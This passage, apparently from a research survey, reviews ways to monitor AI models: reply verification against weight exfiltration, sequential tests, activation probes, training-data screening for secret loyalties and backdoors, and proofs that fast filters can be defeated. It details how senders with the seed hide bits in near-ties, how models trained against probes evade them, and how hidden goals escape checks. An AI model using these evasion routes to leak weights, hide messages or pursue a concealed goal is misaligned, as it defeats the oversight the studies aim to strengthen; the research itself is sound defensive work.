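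Rinberg and colleagues report that, for the largest model they tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification cut the information an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report a false-alarm rate below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the main text. The results assume that the log and the trusted server are secure and that the intruder has no other channel, such as the timing of replies.

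Related work makes the check more sensitive. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares tokens with a trusted copy in the same way. Rinberg and colleagues report that, with 300 tokens, this can detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers with an AUROC above 99.9%, so an operator would struggle to substitute a cheaper model unnoticed. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that replays short stretches of text in a fixed order of calculation and releases tokens only after they pass. This would remove much of the rounding noise that a sender could hide in.

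### Combining weak evidence from many replies

Honest servers also produce mismatches. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first suspicious token will therefore eventually flag an honest server. When they tested this rule with the 2025 thresholds, it flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 replies and missed every stream from a sender who didn't know the seed. The 2025 work had left open how to combine evidence across tokens.

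Their own test works like a series of bets. The monitor first uses honest replies to estimate an upper limit q on how often a reply contains a mismatch that isn't a near-tie. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each reply multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor chooses λ, the size of the bet, from earlier replies only. If the server is honest, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing the same chance of error in estimating q gives a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In practice, the monitor averages seven such bets, each with a different cutoff for what counts as a near-tie.

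The test never flagged an honest stream, and it flagged every stream from a sender without the seed. A sender with the seed can restrict its changes to near-ties, which look like rounding noise. The table shows the highest rate tested for each kind of sender.

| Model | Without the seed: hidden bits per token | Median replies before alarm | With the seed: hidden bits per token | Streams flagged within 250 replies |
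|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test had little success with OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B because their honest replies more often contained mismatches that weren't near-ties, which made the sender's mismatches harder to detect. At 0.030 bits per token, 250 replies of 300 tokens could carry about 2,300 hidden bits. That rate is far too slow for stealing a model but enough for leaking a password. The false-alarm guarantee also no longer holds if the prompts or the serving software change after calibration.

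### What a verified reply proves

A verified reply came from the declared model, prompt and seed, but the model may still have a hidden goal. The reply passes whether that goal came from the prompt or from training. A monitor can read the voucher instruction in the log if it is in the airline's prompt, but the log shows nothing unusual if someone trained the goal into the model. Rinberg and colleagues note a similar gap in their setting, where the method gives no protection if leaking the weights is the model's intended behaviour.

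The operator must also have no control over the seed. Otherwise it could generate several replies and send the one it prefers. If a role-compliant agent recommends the voucher 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten replies will recommend it. That reply would pass the check because the declared model did generate it.

Access to the model and the full prompt also helps with the uncertain baseline. A monitor can run the model many times with and without a suspicious line in the prompt, such as "remember that travellers value flexibility", and measure how much the line changes the recommendations. The baseline is then the model's own rate without the line, rather than a range of acceptable rates. The same comparison for a goal trained into the weights requires a version of the model from before that training.

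### Probes of a model's internal activity

Two models can write the same text with different internal activity, so examining that activity can reveal differences that no test on the text could. A *probe* is a small statistical model that predicts something from this activity.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, trained five open models to copy a 32-bit secret from the prompt into 32 tokens of ordinary-looking text. They fitted a linear probe and a small neural network to recover the secret from the models' internal activity. They flagged a trained model if, at every layer they tracked, a probe recovered the secret clearly better than it did from the same model before training.

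| Stage | Replies that carried the whole secret | Flagged by linear probe | Flagged by neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training to hide secrets | 38% to 62% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| After further training to evade linear probes | 58% to 79% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The two probes missed different models at first, so together they flagged all five. After the further training, the neural probe failed too, even though the models had trained only against linear probes. By then the models scored an average of 3.9% below the originals on standard tests of ability, compared with 2.7% after the first stage.

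Detection recovered when the prompts all followed one template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and both kinds of probe distinguished all five evasive models from their originals. Westphal and colleagues explain that an evasive model mixes the secret with incidental variation in how people phrase their requests, and a template removes most of that variation. But the models hadn't been trained to evade probes on these prompts. Under simplifying assumptions, the theory implies that some trace must remain if the secret still gets through, but not that a probe will find it.

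These probes detect a copy of a known secret, and a goal such as selling vouchers doesn't require one. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trains probes on persuasion itself, including the strategy used and the personality of the person being persuaded. Its experiments ran the probes on a different model from the one that wrote the conversations. A probe used this way has access only to the text, so it can't outperform the best possible test on that text. A monitor has to probe the assistant itself to get past that limit, and even then, detecting persuasion doesn't show who wanted it.

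### Monitoring the training data

A developer can look for a hidden goal in the training data before customers use the model. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random transcripts from each of several datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each transcript was on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the transcripts came from the data used to train a secret loyalty into a model.

| Share of loyalty data | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, loyalty data |
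|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor didn't need to be told who the politician was or what the trigger was, while the black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor knew who the politician was. Even one correct flag could start an investigation. But the samples are tiny. At the lowest share, 100 transcripts would contain only about three from the loyalty data.

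Smaller shares would be much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger during a model's initial training. If those 250 were among a million training documents, a random sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing any. In the samples above, the monitor gave its top rating to about 2% of harmless transcripts and roughly 40% of harmful ones. If it read all million documents at those rates, it would flag about 100 of the 250, along with some 20,000 harmless ones.

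The loyalty data was also unusually easy to recognise because it openly encouraged extreme acts. Training data for a voucher goal could consist entirely of polite, permitted replies, so a monitor would again have to count how often they favour the voucher. Lamerton and Roger warn that data made for subliminal learning might evade this kind of monitoring entirely.

### Why an outside filter cannot catch everything

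Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that monitors can't provide a guarantee without access to a model's internals. They study filters meant to block harmful prompts before they reach a model. They prove that, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

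The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. In the standard example, the solver has to square a value a set number of times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

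The rest of the argument resembles steganography, with computing time in place of a shared key. An attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that only the solution to a puzzle decrypts it, then hides it in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. Innocent prompts need high entropy because repetitive ones vary too little to hide an instruction in.

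This theorem doesn't apply to a filter as slow as the model. Ball and colleagues respond that anyone with a trusted system that powerful would have little reason to use the untrusted model. They also prove two versions that cover every polynomial-time filter, including those slower than the model. In one, the model shares a secret key with the person writing the prompts, and the proof assumes that one-way functions exist. In the other, the model has a public key, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption exists.

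Filtering replies instead of prompts doesn't avoid the problem. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the second model's outputs are harmful according to an idealised judge that neither the model nor the filter has access to. The construction also defines what counts as harm, since the judge solves a puzzle hidden in the text and rates the result.

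This second result matters little for persuasion, because the airline's customer can't solve the hidden puzzle either. If the replies changed what customers chose, a monitor that could simulate customers would detect the effect. The result matters more when the reader is another AI with enough time or the right key to solve the puzzle.

Both results are worst-case results, showing that some model defeats every filter of the given kind, but not that the models people use do so. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tries to bring the theory closer to deployed systems by studying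 such filters together with safety training that leaves every output of the original model possible.

The Ethereum case is a good reason not to rely on a fast filter against a skilled attacker who also helped build the model. It doesn't help estimate how many harmful prompts from ordinary users a filter would miss. That number depends on the prompts those users write and has to be measured in experiments.
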